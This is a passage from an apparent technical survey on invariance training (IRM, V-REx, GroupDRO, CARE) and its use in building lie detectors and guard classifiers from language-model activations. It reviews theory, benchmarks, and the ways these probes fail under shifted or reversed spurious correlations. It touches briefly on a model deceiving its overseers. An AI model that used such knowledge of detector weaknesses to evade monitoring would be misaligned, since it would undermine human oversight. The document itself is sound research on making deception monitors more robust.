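The sum of Z1 and Z2 stays the same across the training environments, although each feature changes. If an invariant feature has mean 1 for lies and variance 1, it classifies 84% of answers correctly in all three environments. Adding Z1 + Z2 to the classifier raises its accuracy to 99.9% in training and satisfies the IRM constraint exactly, but its accuracy in the new environment is 1%. A third training environment with means 2 and −1 would rule out the sum, because the sum's mean would be 1 there.

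Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when E ≤ d_e, a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and beat the invariant predictor in every training environment where the stable combination is strong enough. In the example, Z1 + Z2 alone gets 99.8%.

### Predictors that look invariant only in training

More complex models can hide their use of spurious features without any such combination. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear representation by drawing a ball around the typical examples of each training environment. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside these balls and all features outside them.

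In high dimensions, almost all training examples fall inside the balls. With 1,000 spurious features of variance 1 and balls of radius 39, the theorem bounds the fraction outside at less than one in ten trillion. The penalty is therefore almost zero, and no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. If the means in a new environment are far enough from those in training, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error exceeds 97% in almost any such environment.

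The proof shows that this predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Unlike a linear probe, a fine-tuned text classifier can switch rules between regions as this predictor does. The proof therefore means that a low penalty on the training environments is no evidence that such a classifier will behave the same way elsewhere.

Linear predictors can also have a small penalty because the training environments are too similar. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that when spurious features allow a low loss in highly similar training environments, the IRMv1 penalty can be small there and large in the test environments. In the X1 and X2 example, lowering t² in B from 4 to 1.1 cuts the penalty on the (1/2, 1/2) predictor from 2.25 to 0.0025.

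### The gap between IRMv1 and ideal IRM

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can accept predictors that ideal IRM would reject. They reduce Colored MNIST to a label Y and two inputs, X1 for shape and X2 for colour, all taking values ±1. X1 differs from Y 10% of the time in every environment. X2 differs from Y 20% of the time in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

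Ideal IRM predicts 0.8·X1. The strictest version of IRMv1, with λ approaching infinity, predicts ±0.96 when the inputs agree, which is too extreme, and ±0.29 when they disagree, which is too cautious, with the sign of X1 in both cases. Ideal IRM requires the prediction to be right for each value separately, but IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions together would help, and the two errors cancel in that check in both training environments.

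| Predictor | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ approaching infinity | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The loss is half the squared error. IRMv1 does worse than ordinary training in the test environment, and increasing λ makes it rely more on X2. Adding more environments in which X2 is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change this. With squared loss, this failure arises only when X1 is wrong less than about 15% or more than about 85% of the time, so it does not occur in the original Colored MNIST, which has 25% label noise.

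All three predictors take their sign from X1, so they classify 90% of the test examples correctly with a threshold of zero. But the other two rank the test examples less well than ideal IRM, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.90, because they are most certain about examples whose inputs agree, and they now misclassify half of those.

When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the same error rates, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training. IRMv1 had lost its advantage, but the failure was milder than the theory predicts.

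In real datasets, sampling error also makes even a truly invariant relation look slightly different in each environment. In one example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates by at most 0.005 to simulate sampling error, and the strictest version of IRMv1 then returned zero for every input. A developer must therefore choose a λ large enough to remove spurious features but small enough to tolerate noise, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to do this.

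Even ideal IRM can select an invariant predictor that does worse than another in new environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by environment. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second predictor, which has the higher loss wherever θ is positive.

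### When invariant features determine the label

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examine classification tasks in which the invariant features contain all the available information about the label. For instance, an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow, and the background adds nothing. They argue that most datasets labelled by people are like this. In earlier work they cite, IRM beat ordinary training by 50% on the original Colored MNIST but did no better on a variant in which the digit contained all the information about the label.

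They explain the failure with two features that are each 0 or 1. The label equals the first feature, and the second usually matches it. Any classifier that gives the first feature more weight than the second makes no mistakes in training. Zero errors can't be improved on, so all these classifiers satisfy the IRM constraint, however many environments there are. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.5, with a threshold of 0.75. If the second feature takes the value 10 in a new environment, it contributes 5 and the classifier outputs 1 regardless of the first feature.

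Ahuja and colleagues add a preference for simple outputs, based on the information bottleneck principle, which favours representations that keep only what is needed to predict the label. In theory, they choose the predictor whose output has the lowest entropy among those with low enough error. In practice, they penalize the variance of the output:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(IRMv1 penalty in e) + γ·Var(Φ) ].

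The second feature adds variation to the output without improving accuracy, so the new term pushes its weight towards zero. The guarantee for this case has three main assumptions:

- In training, the invariant features are bounded and a gap separates the two classes.
- In new environments, the invariant features stay within the range seen in training.
- In training, the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise with mean zero.

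The second assumption matters most for a detector meant to catch new kinds of lies. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, without it, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in every new environment. If a gap separates the classes in training, several boundaries fit the training data equally well but can classify new examples differently.

On a synthetic task of this kind with three environments, the variance penalty cut the error rate from 42% to 0% for ordinary training and from 45% to 0% for IRM. With six environments, the penalty brought ordinary training down to 2%, but IRM still had an error rate of 43%. When the invariant features give only part of the information about the label, the guarantee for the combined method covers linear regression and again requires more than 2d environments for d inputs.

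### Counting environments for a probe

A probe on 4,096-dimensional activations has 4,096 weights. Each environment adds one equation, which sets the IRMv1 derivative to zero. With squared loss, the weights that satisfy one equation form an ellipsoid. Twelve environments give twelve equations, which generally leave a 4,084-dimensional surface of probes with zero penalty. These probes differ only in their training loss, so IRMv1 will favour whichever spurious features reduce that loss.

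Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is less demanding because it depends only on the number of spurious dimensions. In their model, IRM needs at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. If spurious features occupy 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, that means 101 environments. Even if every persona and type of deception in the studies described earlier counted as a fully independent environment, the fifteen personas would cover at most 14 spurious dimensions and the sixteen types of deception at most 15.

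The number of environments needed could be smaller if spurious variation lies in only a few directions, even if it affects every coordinate. Researchers could also reduce the number by compressing the activations before training. A probe on ten combinations of the coordinates, one of them invariant, has at most nine spurious dimensions, so twelve environments would pass the threshold. But compression could discard the deception signal, which need not lie in the directions where activations vary most.

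Researchers who build their own environments can deliberately vary known shortcuts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) does this for text classification, changing the strength of spurious correlations from one training set to the next. The shortcuts need to vary independently. In the earlier example, Z1 and Z2 changed in opposite directions, so varying them did not rule out their sum.

Meeting the threshold also protects against every possible new environment, which may be more than a detector needs. In the example with Z1 and Z2, the sum keeps its mean of 4 anywhere on the line through the two training environments, even well beyond them, such as at means of 5 and −1, so the detector would still work there. It fails when a new environment differs from the training environments in a direction in which they did not differ from each other. A few training environments may therefore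 be enough if their differences resemble those that the detector will meet in use.

Kamath and colleagues prove a much more favourable result for some families of environments. If the inputs have finitely many values and their probabilities are an analytic function of the environment's parameters (one that a power series describes near every point), almost any two environments are enough for ideal IRM to identify all the invariant predictors. The result does not extend easily to probes, because the proof requires a continuous range of training environments for continuous inputs, such as activations, or for the IRMv1 constraint.

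Recent theory distinguishes the number of environments from the amount of data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study the problem of finding a k-dimensional invariant subspace of d inputs from n examples in each of E environments. If the environments are diverse enough, the smallest achievable squared error is proportional to

k(d − k)/(n·E).

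More examples per environment can then make up for having fewer environments. For k = 1, d = 4,096 and twelve environments, the expression is 0.34 with 1,000 examples in each and 0.034 with 10,000. However, Zhou and colleagues also show that, if a related problem is as hard as they assume, no efficient algorithm exists for some cases that exhaustive search could solve with a moderate amount of data.

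Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, argues in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that we should judge the truth of a statement by its invariance across relevant transformations of the environment instead of by its probability. He sketches how to test for this invariance with a language model at inference time, rather than training for it as IRM does. Such a test would not need to fit thousands of weights to a handful of environments, but someone would still have to decide which transformations are relevant.

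These objectives also fail when there are too few labelled examples. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can generally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples perfectly. Scaling up the weights and constant of such a fit then drives the logistic loss towards zero in every environment. The IRMv1 derivative, the variance of the losses and the worst-group loss also go to zero, so none of the objectives distinguishes a spurious solution from an invariant one.

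Sagawa and colleagues observed this with GroupDRO in neural networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly. One task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious attribute. GroupDRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

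## Benchmark comparisons with ordinary training on images, text and tables

IRM first succeeded on an artificial task, with settings chosen using test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to invent IRM, compared it with ordinary training under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They found that no method for learning from several environments clearly beat ordinary training on average, and a later study of tabular data found something similar. Critics reply that most of the datasets lack the kind of shift that invariance methods are meant to handle.

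### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into several environments, which this literature calls domains. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic. The other five datasets use real images, and every method tested on them started from the same pretrained image network, ResNet-50.

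For each dataset, the researchers hid each environment in turn, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each of the 14 methods, including ordinary training, per hidden environment. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 models in all.

The table gives results with settings chosen on held-out examples from the training environments. CORAL, the only method in the table not described earlier, matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments.

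| Method | Average accuracy, seven datasets | Accuracy on DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 66.6% | 40.9% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 33.6% |
| GroupDRO | 64.8% | 33.3% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.1% | 38.3% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 41.5% |

No improvement over ordinary training was statistically significant. IRM and V-REx score below ordinary training mostly because of one dataset, DomainNet. On the other six, IRM averages about a quarter of a point below ordinary training, and V-REx averages 0.1 points above it.

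The near-ties partly result from the design. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods become ordinary training at certain settings, such as a penalty weight of zero, and the search could pick those settings. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points. *ERM++* (2023) refined ordinary training further and gained 1% over the leading specialized methods on five of the datasets.

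### Choosing a model without target data

The natural way to choose a method's settings is to test which work best in the target environment, but a developer who has no labelled data from that environment needs another rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing settings, and on Colored MNIST, whether IRM had any advantage depended on the rule.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
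|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 51.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Whole training environments, held out one at a time | 36.7% | 40.3% | 36.9% |
| Examples from the test environment | 57.8% | 67.7% | 67.0% |

These figures are averages over all three choices of hidden environment. Only one of those choices hides the environment with reversed colours, so the figures aren't comparable with those Arjovsky and colleagues reported.

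The first rule fails in the original version of the task because colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, so held-out examples from those environments favour a classifier that relies on colour. Holding out a whole environment doesn't solve this, because colour predicts the label there too. It also leaves only one environment to train on, so IRM can't compare environments while the developer is choosing its settings.

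Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, since any such rule assumes something about how new data will relate to old. They report results under the third rule but don't accept it as a valid way to benchmark. Even under that rule, IRM averaged 66.9% across the seven datasets, compared with 68.7% for ordinary training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the usual protocol may leak information about the test data.

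For a lie detector, the second rule means holding out all lies of one kind at a time. This simulates deployment more realistically than a random split, but it assumes that future lies will differ from the collected ones about as much as the collected ones differ from each other. The third rule needs labelled lies from the target environment, and a developer with enough of them could add them to the training data instead.

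### Shifts in hospitals and surveys

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of datasets whose shifts arose in practice. One task is to find tumours in tissue scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. According to the literature review in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ordinary training on pooled data has also been hard to beat on these datasets.

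In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied this question using 16 prediction tasks on tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research to sort each table's columns by their causal relation to the target. The diabetes task, for example, uses race to define the environments. They classified education and former smoking as causes of diabetes, high blood pressure as an effect, and obesity as only arguably a cause, because insulin treatment can also raise a person's weight.

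In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were the most accurate in both the training environments and the new ones, up to the margin of error. Nastl and Hardt identified columns that were effects of the target in five tasks, and in all five, adding these columns to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment. The same happens under mild shifts in the earlier example with X1 and X2.

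The specialized methods did not help either. Neither IRM nor V-REx outperformed a standard model restricted to the causes and arguable causes on any of the eight tasks that had enough training environments for these methods. ICP returned any variables in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results.

However, the sets of causes were often tiny. In two hospital tasks, Nastl and Hardt counted 5 of 7,491 columns as causes, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the models that used only causes mostly predicted the majority label. A predictor that lacks some of the true causes is not guaranteed to be invariant. The results therefore do not contradict the theory, as Nastl and Hardt say, but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these.

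They also suggest why using every feature might work best. If environments differ only in how common each combination of features is, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. The best classifier for one environment is then the best for all, so there is no reason to discard a feature.

### An invariant language model

Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt on text in *Invariant Language Modeling*. They continued training two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to fill in masked words. Each environment had its own output layer, and the model predicted with the average of all the output layers. Training alternated between environments, updating the shared body of the model and the current environment's output layer. Earlier work had shown that this alternating game settles on a solution to the IRM problem.

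In their first experiment, one environment contained clean Wikipedia articles and the other Wikipedia pages with their full HTML code. They measured perplexity on new clean articles. Perplexity falls as a model gives more probability to the correct words.

| Training | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 4.71 | 3.93 |
| One output layer per environment, treated as separate tasks | 4.65 | 3.74 |
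| Invariant language model | 4.43 | 3.66 |

For RoBERTa, separate output layers alone gave about 70% of the improvement. The test articles also came from the same source as one of the training environments, so the experiment shows that the method can make a model ignore a known nuisance, which is easier than generalising to an environment absent from the training data.

The second experiment used two environments that differed only in their use of gendered words. The invariant model showed less gender bias than the ordinary one when the altered environment was less than about 80% of the size of the unaltered one. Above that, Peyrard and colleagues found no detectable difference in bias between the two models. This is probably because the environments have opposite correlations, which largely cancel when nearly equal amounts of text are pooled, so ordinary training has little bias to learn.

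### Good features with bad weights

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced last-layer retraining, which also relies on balanced data. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, then freezes all but the last layer and refits that layer on a small dataset in which the spurious attribute is no longer correlated with the label. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) explain in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the method rests on the argument that ordinary training already learns the useful features well enough, and that the errors come from how the last layer weights them.

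The cow and camel photographs can illustrate this. Suppose that half the animals are cows and that the background matches the animal in 95% of the training data. Code the animal as +1 or −1 and the background in the same way. The frozen network outputs two features: the animal's code plus noise of variance 1, and the background's code plus noise of variance 0.1. Fitting the last layer by least squares with Gaussian noise gives these results:

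| Data for the last layer | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Accuracy when background matches | Accuracy when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 95% | 0.21 | 0.65 | 99.8% | 6.7% |
| Background matches in 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The features are identical in both rows. The original layer relies more on the background because it is a cleaner signal, and the balanced data removes that bias.

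Lopez-Paz proposes that large networks quickly learn a simple pattern that covers most of the training examples and then memorize the exceptions. If so, a few images of cows on sand in the training set will not stop a network from relying on the background, because it can memorize those images.

A probe is also a last layer fitted on frozen features, so an invariance penalty can change only how the probe weights the subject model's activations, not what they contain. If the developer knows the shortcut, such as an instruction to lie, balancing the data changes the probe's weights more directly.

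The comparison is limited because the image networks learned their features from the same labels that the last layer predicts, whereas a subject model usually gets no labels for deception. Its activations may lack a usable signal, or they may encode deception differently as a conversation goes on, as Lampinen and colleagues found for factual answers. New detector weights cannot make up for a missing signal, and a single set of weights may not work if the encoding changes.

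Last-layer retraining does not always work, even on images. Le and colleagues applied it to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but was still susceptible to spurious correlations. It also requires someone to label the shortcut. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which still uses the method as a baseline, lists it among the methods that need group labels on the validation data.

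### Do the benchmarks contain the right shift?

In the cow and camel example, the original last layer has the higher overall accuracy when more than 83% of the photographs show the animal on its usual background. A benchmark that lowered that share from 95% in training to 85% in the test environment would rank ordinary training first, even though the classifier gets almost every cow on sand wrong. The benchmark would expose this fault only if it lowered the share below 83%.

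Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks fail to reveal whether models rely on spurious features. Their evidence is a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one. If spurious features did harm in the new environment, models that gained accuracy by relying on them should lose it there. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance, and prove that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, says that the spurious correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the test environment.

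An audit of leading datasets found that most still showed accuracy on the line. By this account, the success of ordinary training on such datasets is weak evidence of how it would cope with a harmful shift. But many of the datasets came from real sources, so one could argue that harmful shifts must be rare in practice.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenge that answer in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which the pattern reverses, so that models with higher accuracy in training do worse. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will tend to find some reversals by chance, but they report that the examples within a group also resemble each other in meaning.

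*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends testing methods in many environments and reporting how they perform in the worst few per cent of them, because two methods with the same average performance can differ there. For a monitor, the worst environments may include those in which a model is deceiving its overseers.

Lie detection has at least one documented shift of the harmful kind. In Marks and Tegmark's data, inserting the word "not" reversed the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability. This is closer to Colored MNIST than to a move from photographs to cartoons. Of the seven datasets in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 preprint, Colored MNIST is the only one where the environment changes the relation between image and label.

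Recent results on tasks with strong spurious correlations are more favourable to specialized methods, though the gains vary widely. Zhou and colleagues ran a version of Colored MNIST with different amounts of training data. With 500 examples, IRM reached 72% accuracy in the test environment and ordinary training reached 69%, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. With 2,000 examples, IRM reached 91% and ordinary training 90%. A classifier trained on grey images reached 82% with 500 examples and 93% with 2,000. Zhou and colleagues expect methods of this type to do best when the spurious signal has few dimensions and shifts strongly, and worse on the subtle, high-dimensional shifts typical of DomainBed.

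*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports much larger gains from a method that uses a small amount of unlabelled data from the target environment. The method improved accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset of bird cut-outs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and by 49.5% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Some of the other methods tested did worse than ordinary training. According to the paper, domain-adversarial training and similar techniques can align the spurious attribute across environments instead of the useful features. Operators of a deployed monitor have plenty of unlabelled traffic, so they could provide the data this method needs more easily than they could provide labelled lies, although nobody knows in advance how many lies the traffic contains.

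*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* addresses cases where the relation between inputs and labels itself changes from one environment to another. It proves that, under some conditions, ordinary training on pooled data is suboptimal and a classifier that also uses information about the environment can do strictly better. An invariant predictor discards that information, but a lie detector might need it for conversations in which the encoding of truth reverses.

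## Invariance training applied to language-model activations and guard classifiers

In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO probes on language-model activations. When a shortcut in the training data reversed, these probes did little better than ordinary logistic regression, and sometimes worse. CARE, the paper's own method, did much better on several models. It learns one direction shared by all environments and a correction for each environment, so it keeps some of the information that an invariant predictor discards. None of the paper's tasks involves deception.

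### A shortcut that reverses

The probes take the activation at the last token of a text as input. They learn to distinguish singular from plural subjects, harmful from harmless prompts, or toxic from benign statements about demographic groups.

In the paper's second task, refusal, the environment is the style of the prompt. Vanilla prompts make a request directly, while adversarial prompts disguise it with role-play, a hypothetical or obscure wording. Style predicts the label almost perfectly in the training data, but this correlation disappears or reverses at test time.

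| Data | Harmful prompts that are adversarial | Harmless prompts that are adversarial | Accuracy from style alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and matched test | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Balanced test | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed test | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Karlekar and colleagues used 500 prompts for training and 150 for each test. They also tested the probes on 400 prompts from WildGuard, a separate moderation dataset, of which half were harmful and half adversarial. Gemma-2B, a small chat model from Google, gave these accuracies:

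| Probe | Matched | Balanced | Reversed | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% | 65.7% |
| IRM | 94.3% | 71.4% | 47.5% | 66.3% |
| V-REx | 94.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% | 66.5% |
| GroupDRO | 94.3% | 71.1% | 47.1% | 65.8% |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% | 79.7% |
| CARE, shared direction plus correction | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% | 64.7% |

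The three invariance methods improved on logistic regression by at most one point on the reversed data. CARE's shared direction lost 3.5 points on the matched data and gained 35 on the reversed data.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a larger chat model, are much weaker.

| Probe | Reversed, layer 10 | Reversed, layer 15 | WildGuard, layer 10 | WildGuard, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 33.6% | 37.2% | 61.7% | 63.3% |
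| IRM | 29.5% | 30.7% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| V-REx | 33.2% | 40.8% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| GroupDRO | 32.6% | 35.7% | 61.3% | 62.8% |
| CARE, shared direction | 44.5% | 51.5% | 64.7% | 67.9% |

On the reversed data, the shared direction performs below chance at layer 10 and near chance at layer 15. On WildGuard, it beats the best of the other probes by 3.0 and 3.5 points. With 400 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The paper's significance tests compare 20 training runs with different random seeds, so they do not capture uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

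The grammar task uses the same design, with simple and complex sentences as the environments. On Ministral-3B with the correlation reversed, logistic regression scores 7.2%, V-REx 7.8% and CARE's shared direction 79.4%. Averaged over the seven combinations of model and layer in the grammar and refusal tasks, V-REx scores 2.4 points higher than logistic regression on reversed data, while IRM scores 0.5 points lower and GroupDRO 1.8 points lower.

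For toxicity, the environments are eight target groups. Statements about LGBTQ people make up 65% of the training data, and each of the other seven groups makes up 5%. When all eight groups are equally common in the test, the three invariance methods beat logistic regression on Ministral-3B. Logistic regression scores 74.1%, IRM 75.6%, and V-REx and GroupDRO 77.3%, while CARE's shared direction reaches 83.1%. At layer 9 of GPT-2, however, logistic regression scores 62.7%, higher than the shared direction (61.5%) and all three invariance methods.

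Karlekar and colleagues also tested the toxicity probes on statements about five groups absent from training: Jewish, Latino, Muslim and Native American people, and people with mental disabilities. The shared direction had the highest average accuracy in all three combinations of model and layer, and was the best probe in 11 of the 15 individual comparisons. Of the paper's tests, this one most resembles testing a lie detector on a kind of lie absent from its training data.

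### Why the penalties had little effect

In Colored MNIST, colour matched the label at different rates in the two training environments, which let IRM identify colour as spurious. In the refusal task, the shortcut is prompt style, which also defines the environments. A classifier that reads only style might give every vanilla prompt a 5% probability of being harmful and every adversarial prompt a 95% probability. Its logistic loss is 0.20 in both environments, so the V-REx penalty is zero. Rescaling its predictions would not lower the loss in either environment, so the IRMv1 penalty is also zero.

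Ideal IRM accepts this classifier too, because each style occurs in only one environment and so can't be compared across environments. Ideal IRM would also reject some genuine signs of harm, because harmful prompts make up 5% of one environment and 95% of the other, so the same sign implies a different probability of harm in each.

GroupDRO could have detected the shortcut if the groups had combined the label with the spurious attribute, as in Sagawa and colleagues' work. A classifier that uses only style would then get every prompt in the harmful vanilla group wrong. Karlekar and colleagues instead used the two styles as groups, so these errors are averaged within a group and the average looks the same for both styles. Their comparison also lacks a logistic regression trained on rebalanced data. Both alternatives need only the labels that CARE already uses, and they would be stronger baselines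 for a known shortcut.

The small training sets may also have made the penalties less effective. No task has more than 600 training examples, while even the smallest activations in the study, GPT-2's, have 768 coordinates. A probe could therefore fit every label and make the penalties vanish. Training ended early, once validation accuracy stopped improving, so the probes may not have reached this point. In a related argument about IRM, Lopez-Paz says that labels leave invariant mechanisms severely underspecified because each label provides only a few bits of information.

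The toxicity task avoids the first of these problems because its groups are not a proxy for the label. The penalties' mixed results on toxicity are better evidence of how they perform on activations than their results on refusal, where they scored about the same as logistic regression.

### How CARE splits a direction

An invariance penalty is meant to remove spurious features, and it does not help when the model encodes the concept differently in each environment. CARE, short for Context-Aided Representation Extraction, tries to address both problems by giving each environment its own direction, built from a shared part and a residual:

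1. Learn one vector w₀ for all environments and one vector w_z for each environment z.
2. Subtract from w_z whatever part of it points along w₀. The rest is orthogonal to w₀.
3. Scale both parts to length 1. Call the results u and r_z.
4. Score an activation h from environment z as c = u·h + r_z·h + b, where b is a constant.

For instance, if w₀ is (1, 0) and w_z is (0.6, 0.8), step 2 leaves (0, 0.8) and step 3 rescales it to (0, 1). The residual is orthogonal to the shared direction, so it doesn't duplicate anything measured along that direction.

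Training minimizes

λ₁·(average loss of c) + λ₂·(average loss of r_z·h) + λ₃·(invariance penalty on u·h + b′),

where b′ is a second constant and the averages run over the environments. The first term, the joint loss, trains both parts to predict the label together. The second makes each residual predict the label by itself within its own environment, so that it does not become useless. The third is optional and can be the V-REx penalty, the IRM penalty or the gap between the worst environment's loss and the mean loss.

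An operator can use the shared direction alone, which requires no knowledge of the environment, or add the residual when the environment is known. For a lie detector, adding the residual works only if the operator can identify the environment before deciding whether the answer is a lie. This would be possible if environments were defined by the subject model, the language or the persona in the system prompt, but not if they were defined by the kind of lie.

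The swap-cost test checks whether the residuals carry the concept by measuring how much the full score's accuracy changes when each example uses another environment's residual instead of its own environment's. A change near zero means the accuracy comes from the shared direction. Karlekar and colleagues tried this on constructed data, adding known concept directions to noise taken from real GPT-2 activations. They again trained with a strong correlation between label and environment and tested with the correlation reversed.

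| Where the concept lies | Logistic regression | V-REx | CARE with V-REx penalty, own residual | Swap cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction only | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% | Near zero |
| Shared direction and residuals | 100% | 100% | 100% | Small |
| Residuals partly oppose the shared direction | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.7% | Large |
| Conflicting directions, nothing shared | 54.1% | 57.7% | 96.4% | Large |

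In the last case, no single direction works in both environments, and an invariance penalty cannot create one. A simpler two-stage method fits a pooled logistic regression and then adds a residual for each environment. It reaches 92.8%, so most of the gain comes from having residuals at all.

Deception could resemble the cases at either end of this table. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth directions for different tasks occupy orthogonal subspaces, which would make residuals valuable. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes failed to detect some kinds of lie that were missing from their training data, but a probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. This suggests that the different kinds share a usable direction, which ordinary training can find when the data covers all of them.

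### Where CARE's advantage comes from

The CARE probe that scored 81.5% on Gemma-2B used no invariance penalty. The weight of its second loss, chosen using validation data, was also zero, leaving only the joint loss. Its advantage over the IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO probes therefore cannot come from a better penalty.

In other settings, the penalties did affect CARE. Averaged over all ten combinations of task, model and layer, the shared direction was 84.5% accurate without a penalty, about 88% with V-REx and 89% with the worst-environment penalty. The IRM penalty reduced accuracy to about 71%. But these accuracies come from validation data with the same correlation as the training data, so a more accurate probe may be relying more on the shortcut.

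The paper also proves that CARE can recover the right decomposition under idealized conditions. The proof codes the label y as +1 or −1 and assumes activations of the form

h = y·(v + γ·v_z) + noise.

Here v is the shared concept direction, v_z is an orthogonal direction specific to environment z, both have length 1, and γ > 1. With suitable positive weights on the first two losses, the unique solution has v as its shared direction and the v_z as its residuals. The theorem requires half the examples in every environment to be positive and some weighted average of the v_z, with negative weights allowed, to equal zero. With two environments, v_1 and v_2 must therefore point in exactly opposite directions.

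The refusal experiment does not meet these conditions. Harmful prompts make up 5% of one environment and 95% of the other, and the winning Gemma-2B probe omits one of the two losses. Even if the conditions were met, the theorem would offer a lie detector limited protection, because a spurious feature that accompanies lies in every environment would be part of v.

More likely, the residuals absorb the shortcut, so the shared direction can measure the concept. On the grammar task with Ministral-3B, the full score was 93.3% accurate on matched data, 50.0% on balanced data and 6.1% on reversed data, close to what a classifier would get from the environment alone. The shared direction was 99.0%, 89.7% and 79.4% accurate, respectively.

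CARE apparently doesn't need correct environment labels for this. Karlekar and colleagues repeated the grammar task with the environment labels flipped at random half the time, so they carried no information. On reversed data, the shared direction's accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 75.0% on Ministral-3B, and it rose from 83.5% to 88.0% on GPT-2. Logistic regression scored 7.2% and 19.2% in the same settings. Karlekar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the shared direction is stable. The result also means that most of CARE's advantage over logistic regression on this task does not depend on comparing environments.

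That leaves the form of the probe, which is a sum of two orthogonal directions of fixed length. The fixed length could matter because an ordinary probe can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its weights, whereas CARE can do so only by finding directions that separate the classes more widely. The two-stage method uses the same sum of directions at test time, but its shared direction scored only 47.0% on Gemma-2B's reversed data. It differs from CARE in that it trains the directions separately and doesn't fix their lengths, and no ablation tests these two changes independently.

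### Consistency under rewording

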